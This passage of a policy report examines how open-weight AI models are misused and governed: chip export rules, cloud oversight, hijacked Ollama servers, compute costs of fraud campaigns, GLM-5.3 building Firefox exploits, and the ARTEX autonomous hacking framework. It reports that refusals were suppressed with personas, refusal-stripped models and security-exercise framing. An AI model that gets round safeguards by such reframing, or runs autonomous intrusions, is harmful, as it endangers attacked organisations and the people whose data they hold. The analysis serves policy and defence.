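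The confusion affected chip sales. On 31 May 2026 the department issued guidance that selling high-end AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China requires a licence, though buyers could keep using chips they already had. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, thought the guidance implied that American firms had been making such sales illegally, and blamed the department's earlier failure to enforce its rules (FDD, 2026). The narrow supply chain lets a government refuse chips to a rival, but the administration had also chosen to loosen some restrictions. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee.

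The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it formally cancelled most of the January 2025 rule, including the export category for model weights. That category was the only part of US export rules written specifically for weights. Publishing weights still needs no export licence.

In its place, BIS extended its chip controls to remote use. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent time on the same chips in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China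 or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

BIS set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. That many chips would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is strict by the standards of frontier training, but it is still nearly a hundred times the size of an eight-chip server. The rule could make it harder for a Chinese developer to train the next big open model abroad, which would affect what everyone can download later. It doesn't stop a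 gang in any country from renting one server to run the current model.

### What a cloud company can see

Rules about remote access depend on the companies that rent out the chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that these companies act as intermediaries for the government, as banks do when they check customers and report suspicious transfers. The companies would have four jobs: protecting the models on their machines from theft, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying what customers tell regulators, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

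A cloud company already knows who pays the bill, which chips the customer uses, how many, and for how long. It can probably also tell from technical data about the hardware whether the customer is training a model or running one, because the two put different loads on the chips and the connections between them. It can add up the customer's total compute, which would be enough to tell a regulator that the customer had crossed a training threshold.

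Without access to the customer's code and data, the company can't tell what a model is training on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. It also can't normally read the questions that a customer puts to a model running on rented chips. A customer's bill would look similar whether they used GLM-5.3 to write exploits or to fix the vulnerabilities they exploit.

Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will fill some of these gaps. It runs a customer's work in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read, and with further research it might let customers prove selected facts about their work while keeping the rest secret. A legitimate customer could use such proofs to reassure a regulator, but an attacker who wasn't required to provide them could use the same technology to hide work from the cloud company.

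Another difficulty is that many of the largest cloud companies also develop AI or partner closely with companies that do. Google, for example, doesn't need to rent chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, but the company would then be reporting on itself.

### What identity checks would add

A know-your-customer check requires a seller to establish who a buyer is and what the purchase is for. Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report any who trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers buying compute on the same scale, since a dangerous training run can also happen in the United States.

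Such checks make sense for very large purchases. Few customers buy that much, and each spends enough to justify days of paperwork by the seller. The checks would link a training run to a legal entity that a government can question or sue, and leave a record for investigators if something goes wrong. A determined state could still set up a front company. The November rule makes this more tempting because it depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based and on what the supplier knows.

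Checks at that level would miss nearly all misuse of open models, however, because the attackers rent too little compute. Catching them would require the government to lower the threshold to about a single server, which rented for about $45 an hour at the prices Sastry and colleagues use. The check would then also apply to university groups, start-ups, hospitals running their own models and many hobbyists. It would tell the cloud company who its customers were but not what they were doing. Names can help the police find out who rented a server after an attack, and collecting them may deter people who have something to lose, but they don't help much in picking out an attacker beforehand from thousands of ordinary customers.

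The risk to privacy rises in the same way. Sastry and colleagues argue that checks on direct buyers of large amounts of compute would impose almost no burden on consumers, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from these controls. They worry about going further because records of people's computing can reveal their health, politics or business plans, and a central store of such records would attract thieves. Governments could use the records against critics, and large companies could lobby for rules that burden smaller competitors. Cloud customers also want assurance that the company renting them chips isn't studying their work, particularly if that company sells AI models too.

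A government can't set a compute threshold that both protects privacy and reaches people who misuse open models. Checks that apply only to the largest buyers intrude least on privacy, but people who misuse open models are rarely among those buyers.

Heim and colleagues add that oversight has to be international, or customers will move to countries with looser rules. This is a serious problem even for overseeing large training runs. It nearly defeats oversight of someone who needs only one server, since they can rent it from almost anywhere in a few minutes.

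### Renting chips and hosting models

Many people who use a large open model don't run it themselves. They pay a company that has downloaded the weights to run it for them over the internet, much as OpenAI does with its closed models. Heim and colleagues' main proposal covers companies that rent out hardware and leaves out this kind of service, but the service matters a great deal for open weights because the host handles every question and answer.

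| | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company renting out chips | Who pays, how many chips, how long, probably training or inference | Questions and answers, purpose | Limit the number of chips, cut off the customer |
| Company hosting an open model | Who pays, every question and answer | What the customer does with the answers | Filter requests, look for abuse, ban the account |
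| Owner of an exposed model server | That the machine is busy | That a stranger is using it | Add a login, once they notice |

Without a new kind of chip or a treaty, a host could restore most of the safeguards that are lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. It could run the filters that came with the model, or better ones, look for patterns of abuse across its customers, and share what it finds with the developer.

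Hosts have weaker reasons than closed developers to filter requests for misuse. A host usually competes on price with others offering the same model, and filters cost money and annoy customers. If one host refuses a request, the customer can take it to another. If every host refuses, the customer could still rent chips and run the weights directly, and the chip provider would see only the billing records. Safeguards at hosts would therefore mostly stop people who lack the skill or patience to run the model themselves, including many novices.

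Safeguards at hosts would also bring back some of the disadvantages that open models avoid. A hospital that chose an open model for privacy would not want a host reading its patient records for signs of abuse. A cautious host might refuse the same requests from security researchers that closed services do. Governments that wanted these safeguards would do better to require them only for a few dangerous subjects.

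### Stolen accounts and open servers

All of these checks assume that the person using the chips is the customer who paid for them, which is often untrue. In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for using stolen passwords or keys to run AI models on somebody else's account. Sysdig calculated that an attack could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day. By 2025 criminals were reselling this access in bulk, through servers that relayed billions of tokens charged to victims' accounts.

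In June 2026 Sysdig found someone using another person's compute to build a hacking tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder had found a server running Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. Ollama doesn't require a password unless the owner adds one. Anyone who finds an unprotected server online can use its models for free, without an account that identifies them.

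The operator had connected the server to software that carried out an attack in stages. It identified the programs running on a target, matched them to known flaws, wrote code to exploit those flaws, searched the compromised machine for passwords, and decided what to try next. The model made the choices at each stage. Because the tool sent its full instructions to the server with every request, Sysdig could see how it worked. The first session, on 12 June, lasted about eight and a half hours, and the operator kept adding stages and rewriting old ones throughout. The tool connected again two days later with all the additions in place.

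Every target was on a private network, including practice applications that the operator had built and a range of addresses used by a hacking-training site. Clark therefore doesn't rule out a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was illegal. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such intrusions, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger, but it published the instructions it captured and was open about the lack of real victims. Zenity Labs, which put decoy servers online to see who would use them, independently caught three operators doing much the same between March and May 2026. Two ran automated hacking frameworks, and the third used an AI coding agent with a persona meant to suppress refusals.

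The stolen compute may not have let the operator do anything new. Three of the four open-weight models that the operator requested had between 4 and 8 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer. The fourth was a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama with its refusals removed. The tool also requested three closed models that Ollama doesn't offer, and Clark infers that the operator had switched the tool from paid services to the free server. The theft saved the operator money, because the tool makes hundreds of requests per attack. It also meant that no company received the operator's name or payment, or had a record of the conversation.

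Independent researchers have counted about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. Many are probably modest machines that could not run a model like GLM-5.3. An attacker could still use many of the servers at once, because copies of a model can work on separate targets without a fast connection between them. The servers could not be used this way to train a frontier model, because training needs thousands of chips in constant communication.

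Sastry and colleagues thought that theft of compute was a minor problem, because owners can detect intruders, for instance by monitoring power use and computing time, and then easily expel them. This is persuasive for a large cluster. If someone took over a thousand expensive chips for a month, the real users would complain within hours. But the owner of a forgotten Ollama server isn't monitoring it, since an owner who was would have set a password. Clark notes that such an owner might see a busier machine and an open connection, but no sign of an attack.

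Stolen compute weakens identity checks most among small users, where they were already weak. If a thief logs in with a customer's stolen key, the cloud company sees a customer who has passed every check, and investigators who follow its records will find the victim. On an exposed server, there is no seller to check identity. Stricter checks could also make the problem worse by raising the black-market price of a verified account.

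Measures that don't depend on identity are more reliable. A spending limit stops a thief even if they have a valid key, and an alert for sudden changes in use can catch someone who has passed every identity check. For exposed servers, Clark recommends requiring a login to use the model and blocking access from the public internet, as companies have long been told to do with their databases.

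## How much compute misuse takes

Whether controls on chips can stop an attacker depends on how many chips the attack needs. A desktop computer is enough to generate thousands of fraudulent emails. In October 2026 researchers showed that breaking into an up-to-date web browser took about $1,000 of computing, once they had done the preparation. Training a new frontier model still takes a data centre.

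### Memory and speed

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer needs enough fast memory to hold the weights. The amount depends on how many weights, or parameters, the model has and how many bits store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.3 comes in two sizes. The smaller, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, which fills the memory of two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a user would want a third chip. The full GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, according to the cloud company Spheron.

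| Bits per parameter | 8-billion-parameter model | GLM-5.3-Flash | Full GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 640 GB | 1,500 GB |
| 8 | 8 GB | 320 GB | 750 GB |
| 4 | 4 GB | 160 GB | 375 GB |
| 2 | 2 GB | 80 GB | 188 GB |

Further down the table, the model is compressed by rounding each weight to fewer bits. A model usually loses little quality at 8 bits and noticeably more at 2 or 3. Real files are also somewhat larger than the formula suggests. One "4-bit" version on Hugging Face, tiyuvta's *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4*, stores 4.5 bits per weight including scaling factors, for a total of 180 gigabytes. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide from a company that makes software for running compressed models, gives 102 gigabytes of memory for a "1-bit" version. That is about 2.5 bits per weight, so the label evidently doesn't describe the whole model.

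Speed depends on how much work each token takes. GLM-5.3-Flash is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's weights for each token, in this case 18 billion of 320 billion. As the software company MindStudio explains, the user needs enough memory for all the weights, but the model needs only as much computation as a much smaller one. The chip still has to read 18 billion weights from memory for each token, which at 4 bits per weight is 9 gigabytes. A computer that reads 270 gigabytes a second can therefore write at most 30 tokens a second in one conversation.

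The blogger jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, cites a test in which a home machine costing about $6,000 ran GLM-5.3-Flash at around 20 tokens a second. An Apple desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory, starting at about $9,500, can hold the same model with less compression. The full GLM-5.3 would fit on that desktop only if compressed to around 2 bits per weight.

At twenty tokens a second, the $6,000 machine would write about 1.7 million tokens a day. A fraudster would rarely need more than that, but a hacker might. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one run at its simulated company network, and the machine would take 58 days to write that many. The real time would be shorter because many of a hacking agent's tokens are input, which the machine can read faster than it writes, but the attack would still be slow.

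Extra chips can speed up one conversation or run many at once. A data-centre server reads the weights once and uses them for dozens of conversations, so a hosting company can usually produce tokens more cheaply than someone with a desktop. But running the model on a desktop gives an attacker privacy.

### Fraud on ten old chips

Many kinds of fraud may not need a model as large as GLM-5.3-Flash. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND study, examined how small a capable model can be and estimated how much compute several well-known frauds and influence campaigns would take with models of that size.

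For the first part, Puri downloaded the results of more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score was its average on six tests of skills such as following instructions, mathematics and science. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given score and found the size below which the smallest quarter fell. For a score of 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025, judging by when Puri collected the sources. A fall from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion would cut the memory needed at 4 bits per parameter from 35 gigabytes to 3.5, which an ordinary laptop has.

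A score of 35 per cent is modest, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent. Puri also accepts that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The trend is still believable, because it appeared on each of the six tests and larger versions of Meta's Llama models lost much of their lead over smaller ones.

In the second part Puri reconstructed four campaigns from real cases:

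- Fraudulent emails to staff, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. The model would write about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks.
- Disinformation, modelled on a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum.
- Fake nude images of real people, used for extortion. The model would make about 100,000 images over one to three months.
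- Telephone fraud in a cloned voice, with the computer listening, composing a reply and speaking it within a second or two.

Puri measured how much work small text, image and speech models did on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The study then simulated each campaign many times, varying the length of the messages, the duration and the size of the language model, from 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri multiplied the upper end of the 95 per cent range of results by ten, to allow for work the simulation had left out, such as researching the victims. Even then, ten V100s were enough for every campaign. Puri found that ten cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay.

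The estimates for text are easy to check. If each of the 65,000 posts is 75 tokens long, the disinformation campaign comes to 4.9 million tokens. The $6,000 machine in jyn's example could write that in under three days using GLM-5.3-Flash, a model more than ten times as large as any in Puri's simulation. If the model reasoned before each post and so wrote ten times as many tokens, three such machines would finish in ten days.

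### Why a lower threshold would catch the wrong people

Puri argues that if governments lowered their compute thresholds to cover campaigns that fall far below them, the change would affect ordinary users first, and estimates the compute that five everyday tasks require. The last row of the table below adds the disinformation campaign for comparison. Its figure comes from Puri's assumptions about the number and length of posts and the size of the model, and the usual rule that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token.

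| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 employees | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a system that recommends adverts | 1 million–10 million |
| Disinformation campaign | 10,000–600,000 |

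Puri's estimates for the call centre and the email screening are well below the one for the disinformation campaign, although Puri writes that every one of the everyday tasks needs more compute than any of the campaigns. The email estimate is too low, because Puri counts 800,000 tokens when a thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each receive 10 million. The corrected estimate is about 10,000 trillion operations, which is still only at the bottom of the disinformation campaign's range.

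A weaker version of the argument is correct, and it is enough to rule out a lower threshold. Even the largest version of the disinformation campaign takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 170 million times fewer than the 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order. An H100 at full speed would finish the work in ten minutes. A threshold low enough to cover the campaign would also cover laboratories predicting protein shapes, companies training advertising systems and almost anyone else who rents a chip for an afternoon. The people running the campaign could still stay below it by spreading the work over several weeks and computers.

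The biggest doubt about Puri's study is whether models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns. As direct evidence, Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were politically persuasive, and others in which people recognised fake faces or cloned speech from very small models only about 60 per cent of the time. The evidence for phishing is indirect. It comes from an experiment with Claude 3.5, a closed model, and Puri infers that small open models could do as well because several have since overtaken it in a public ranking. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that small models are good enough. This doubt matters less for text than it did in January, because a desktop computer can now run a far larger model.

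The telephone estimate covers only one live conversation. A gang that wanted to hold ten thousand conversations at once would need up to ten thousand times as much compute. Puri also assumes that the fraudsters already control the email accounts they write from, so the study shows that the need for compute wouldn't stop them, but not that they would succeed.

All four campaigns depend on text, images or speech that people find convincing, which a small model can often produce. The size and quality of the model matter far more for finding a way into well-defended software, because a model that can't do one of the necessary steps will fail however long it runs.

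### Breaking into Firefox

Epoch AI tested the full GLM-5.3 on this harder kind of task. It gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version was released. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

Ament and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 per version. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026), a German trade press article, adds that the model chose which flaws to use and worked without help after its first instruction.

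The six successes are not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found again in each attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 can break into that release at the same price, and Epoch AI expects doing so to be substantially harder.

The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome, but it failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

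Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. That test had a different goal, so the two success rates aren't comparable. GLM-5.3 made it possible for people without access to Mythos Preview to attempt this kind of work.

*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla began releasing updates faster in September. Firefox and Chrome now both release them weekly, which shortens the time an exploit stays useful, but a week is still much longer than the 12 to 48 hours that GLM-5.3 needed. KIberblick reports that Epoch AI is more worried about routers and phones, whose owners often wait weeks or months for a fix.

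### A thousand dollars after a hundred thousand

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. That is at least $16,700 for each of six versions.

An attacker might need less than the experiment's $100,000. Epoch AI wanted to know whether the method worked reliably and had to keep the experiment away from real users, whereas a criminal needs only one success and wouldn't mind affecting real users. The experiment doesn't show how much less a criminal could have spent.

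RAND's lone novice, with up to $1,000 and a few days, could pay for one attack and none of the preparation. Ament and colleagues designed their test to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they are researchers who know how to set up such a test and tell whether it has worked. Anthropic made a stronger claim about its own models, though the person it describes could still be an expert. The Decoder quotes the company as writing that "a lone operator" could turn a month of fixes into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars.

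If somebody published a working set-up, a novice would pay only to run it, and could afford an attack that had cost its first user a hundred times as much. People already share altered models, including a copy of GLM-5.3-Flash that jyn linked to about a week after the model came out. Software for directing the model is just as easy to copy.

A criminal group could spread the cost of preparation over many releases. RAND assumes such a group can spend up to $1 million on an operation. If it spent $100,000 on preparation and then $1,000 on each weekly release of a browser for a year, the total would be $152,000, or about $2,900 per release. This assumes that the method keeps working, which is doubtful after the October fix. The group would also have to spend the preparation money before knowing whether the attack would work on its target. If it had chosen Chrome, it would have lost $100,000,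 a serious loss but only a tenth of the maximum budget.

Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai itself, and none of the companies' safeguards intervened. The researchers' actions looked just like an attacker's, except that they had described the work as a security exercise. A criminal using the same services in autumn 2026 would probably have gone unnoticed.

Stricter hosts would not have made the attack much more expensive for anyone able to run the model on rented chips. At the prices that Sastry and colleagues used, renting an eight-chip server for two days costs $2,160, and the full GLM-5.3 fits on one such server at 4 bits per weight.

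### What still takes a lot of compute

Nearly all attackers still lack the compute to train a frontier model from scratch. Ten V100s, enough for any of Puri's campaigns, would need about 2,500 years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. Few actors control the chips that could do it in months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, 72 per cent went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

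*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that distillation and the reuse of existing models can produce comparable abilities with less compute, keeping a developer under the training thresholds. Most attackers don't need to do either, because they can download a finished model.

Operations that need many agents at once are also expensive. If $1,000 buys at most two days of work by one agent of the kind Epoch AI used, a month costs at least $15,000. A criminal group with $1 million could run about 65 of these agents for a month. Running a thousand agents for that long would cost $15 million, which is more than RAND allows for a routine state operation. Weaker models are much cheaper, as AISI's costs per run show, and would be good enough for simpler jobs such as sorting stolen documents. Attackers are limited by their budgets, because the world has plenty of chips. Stewart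 (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI estimates there could soon be nearly two billion AI agents if they ran on cheap models.

Puri accepts that limits on compute help where harm grows with scale, and gives mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones as examples. A government that wanted to read and summarise every message its citizens sent would need far more computing than the disinformation campaign. Scale matters less where a single success does the damage. For example, an attacker can use one working browser exploit against every visitor to a web page.

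Long searches for flaws in hard targets are more difficult to classify. GLM-5.3 may have failed against Chrome because it cannot do some necessary step, in which case more chips would not help. It may also be able to succeed, but only rarely. Suppose the $100,000 had paid for 100 separate attempts at $1,000 each. With a 3 per cent chance of success per attempt, all 100 would still fail about one time in twenty. The experiment therefore can't rule out a 3 per cent success rate, at which an exploit for Chrome would cost about $33,000 on average. Some of the money presumably went on preparation, so there were fewer real attempts and the evidence is weaker still.

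If success is rare but possible, compute is what limits an attacker, and a state willing to pay for thousands of attempts has a large advantage over a gang. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulatory thresholds based on training compute miss a related risk. Letting a model reason for longer, or having it try many times and keeping the best result, can make it more dangerous without further training.

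How long the expense will protect hard targets depends on how quickly it falls. *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI (Roodman, 2026), finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, a search that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 a year from now. However, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price buyers pay per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and the extra tokens cost more than the lower prices per token save.

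Both findings can be true. Roodman tracks the lowest price of doing something that AI could already do, while Zhu's buyers include people paying for newer models that do more work on each task. The falling price that Roodman describes helps an attacker whose target stays the same, such as a router that nobody updates. Attackers who target browsers may have to keep paying for newer models and longer searches, because browsers change. Mozilla, for example, uses frontier models to find and fix flaws in Firefox.

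However, Ament and colleagues named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model that might do better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, and Moonshot AI published that model's weights less than a week later.

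## The steps between a model and a harm

The third account of where the danger lies starts from the fact that someone who has downloaded a capable model, and has a computer that can run it, still has to commit the crime. Anyone can lawfully get the weights, and many attacks need little computing power, so a shortage of either rarely stops an attacker. Attackers are stopped by the lack of something else the plan needs, such as skill, materials, a victim within reach or the nerve to go through with it.

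### What the attacker still needs

An attack usually fails if any one of its steps fails, so the chances of success at each step multiply. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, the whole attack works about 3 per cent of the time. A model that raises the chance to 90 per cent at two of the steps raises the overall chance to about 10 per cent, which matters a lot to a criminal who can try hundreds of times. But if one of the steps is growing a dangerous microbe, and the attacker has a one in a thousand chance of managing it, even perfect help with the other four can't raise the overall chance above one in a thousand.

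| Harm | Steps | Where a model helps most | What the attacker still has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Choose a target, get in, gain wider access, take or lock the data, profit from it | Getting in and gaining wider access | A victim with weak defences, and a way to collect and launder the money |
| Biological attack | Choose an agent, obtain it, grow it, keep it potent, release it | Planning, and advice when an experiment fails | Materials, equipment and practised hands |
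| Fraud | Find victims, win their trust, get them to pay, move the money | Winning trust | Bank accounts that will receive the money |
| Sexual deepfake | Collect photographs, make the image, send or publish it | Making the image | Almost nothing, if the victim's photographs are online |

Models help most with steps that consist of text, code or pictures. They may also affect whether a person dares to act, since someone who can do everything alone has no accomplice who might talk to the police. This effect is harder to measure.

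### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

Hacking offers the best evidence, because by late 2026 people were using AI agents to attack real organisations in large numbers. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September. It explained that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to somebody else's AI account.

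The software that worried the NCSC most was ARTEX, which a developer calling themselves Autumn-27 posted on GitHub in the summer. The developer said it was for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that a user types a goal in ordinary language and ARTEX divides the work among several AI agents. ARTEX has no model of its own and sends its requests to whichever one the user has connected, either a closed model such as Claude or GPT or an open one such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

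The agents then map the target's websites, try leaked passwords, look for services left without a login, and use each success to gain more access. Some intrusions went from the first look at a target to an account with special privileges in less than three hours. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to take the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another campaign hit customers of a backup service, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, and through them reached more than 2,250 further accounts. But the FBI reports that security software on the victims' machines blocked several attempts to move on to the servers that control a company's whole network.

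ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it. The removal had little effect, as with a published model, and in early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the public internet.

The NCSC stressed that the agents exploited no new weaknesses and used tools that a typical attacker could already get. It said basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also noisy and so easier to detect, though the NCSC warned that later software might be stealthier. The FBI focused more on the attackers, saying that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Both descriptions can be right, since old techniques do more damage when many more people can use them.

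Figures from Japan suggest how large the rise may have been. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate grew about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. It may also overstate the number of attacks, because one break-in at a supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

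The number of software flaws that attackers exploit roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. That share is 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 the year before, so the steady percentage is weak evidence that the alarm is exaggerated. The statistic also leaves out much of what ARTEX does, because an attacker can get in just as well with a leaked password or a forgotten key, and neither appears in a list of flaws.

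On 5 December the FBI issued a second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, as a presidential order requires. It describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards automated attacks, and says that such campaigns had hit several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named neither victims nor culprits. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, relayed a New York Times report in which officials tied the tool to break-ins at the CIA and the FBI.

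A series of outages in November affected Microsoft's office software, American air traffic and several banks. The outages began just as the FBI published its first alert, but they probably had nothing to do with AI. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of them.

### How much of it came from open models

The FBI's first alert contains the most direct evidence on this question. Analysts examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models far ahead. The FBI's explanation is that the models were capable enough, were cheap, and showed no reluctance when the user described the work as security testing.

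DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but it also sells access to the models, as do many hosting companies. ARTEX is built to connect to such services, so many of the attackers were probably paying customers of one. If so, the provider could have read their requests and closed their accounts. Publishing the weights wasn't why the attackers went unnoticed, though it did help them, because a ban by one host would not have stopped them.

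The attacks would also have continued without open models. The NCSC mentioned illegal resellers alongside open models and gave no figures for either, and ARTEX works with Claude and GPT. Without DeepSeek, an attacker could have bought stolen access to a closed model, but would have had to pay more and word requests more carefully. In AISI's tests in July, a long hacking run with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much as one with Anthropic's Opus models. Cheap models probably increased the number of attacks, because attackers can try thousands of unlikely targets when an agent costs almost nothing to run.

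Better software for directing the models may have contributed more to the rise in attacks than the models themselves. People could download DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 before ARTEX became popular, and the NCSC dates the rise to the months after. The much stronger GLM-5.3 also came out in late August, so timing alone can't show which mattered more. But the attackers mostly chose DeepSeek Flash, which suggests they didn't need the strongest open model to get past a forgotten login.

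The rest of the autumn's evidence is weaker. Japan's breach reports and the December warning don't identify the models, and hackers working for China would have had plenty of other ways to attack the CIA. Overall, the evidence supports the fairly modest claim that models with public weights were the usual choice in one very popular hacking tool and made it cheaper to use. No public evidence shows that any of the major breaches depended on them.

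### Whether an open Mythos would have been a disaster

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, and several people predicted what would happen if others got a similar model. Lambert collected some of these forecasts. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if criminals or hostile states got the model, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout if such abilities spread "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "it would be chaos" and expected attackers to have new flaws to exploit in nearly all software.

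Lambert thought such forecasts were exaggerated and that an open Mythos would have been "more or less fine", with attacks growing faster but no new kind of danger. Lambert argued that critics of open models had in effect predicted that current open models would cripple essential computer systems, that events could refute this prediction, and that the critics were "set up to be wrong".

After the wave of critical flaws people called "Black October", Lambert stood by most of the argument but gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted an unstable period rather than a catastrophe. Lambert also pointed to the steps that remain after someone finds a flaw. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for instance, works only if the attacker can get people to visit a particular web page.

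By early December neither side had been fully right. Attackers had got into the systems of the CIA, the FBI and, reportedly, the European Commission, but hospitals, power grids and payment systems had not collapsed. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the November outages to technical problems, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident. Lambert's forecast that an existing problem would grow faster fits these events better than Wiblin's forecast of disaster, although growth was very fast in Japan, where breach reports rose eightfold. Anthropic's wording was too cautious for events to refute it.

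The comparison is also unfair to the people who predicted disaster, because they were talking about a release in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, when defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for more than four months. If criminals had received the same model in April, those flaws would still have been unfixed. A quiet September therefore shows that the world could cope with an open model of this kind after defenders had a head start, which is a weaker conclusion than Lambert's.

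The attacks also differed from the forecasts. The agents of autumn 2026 mostly used well-known weaknesses rather than the undiscovered flaws Mowshowitz worried about. Undiscovered flaws may be less useful to criminals than they sound, because easier ways in are so common. Spies may also have been using such flaws secretly, in which case the public will find out late or never.

Even the costliest attacks depended heavily on people. In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews. The thieves also hijacked an AI tool, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that it was Binance's own. Limits on open weights would not have prevented the hijacking.

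### What defenders gain

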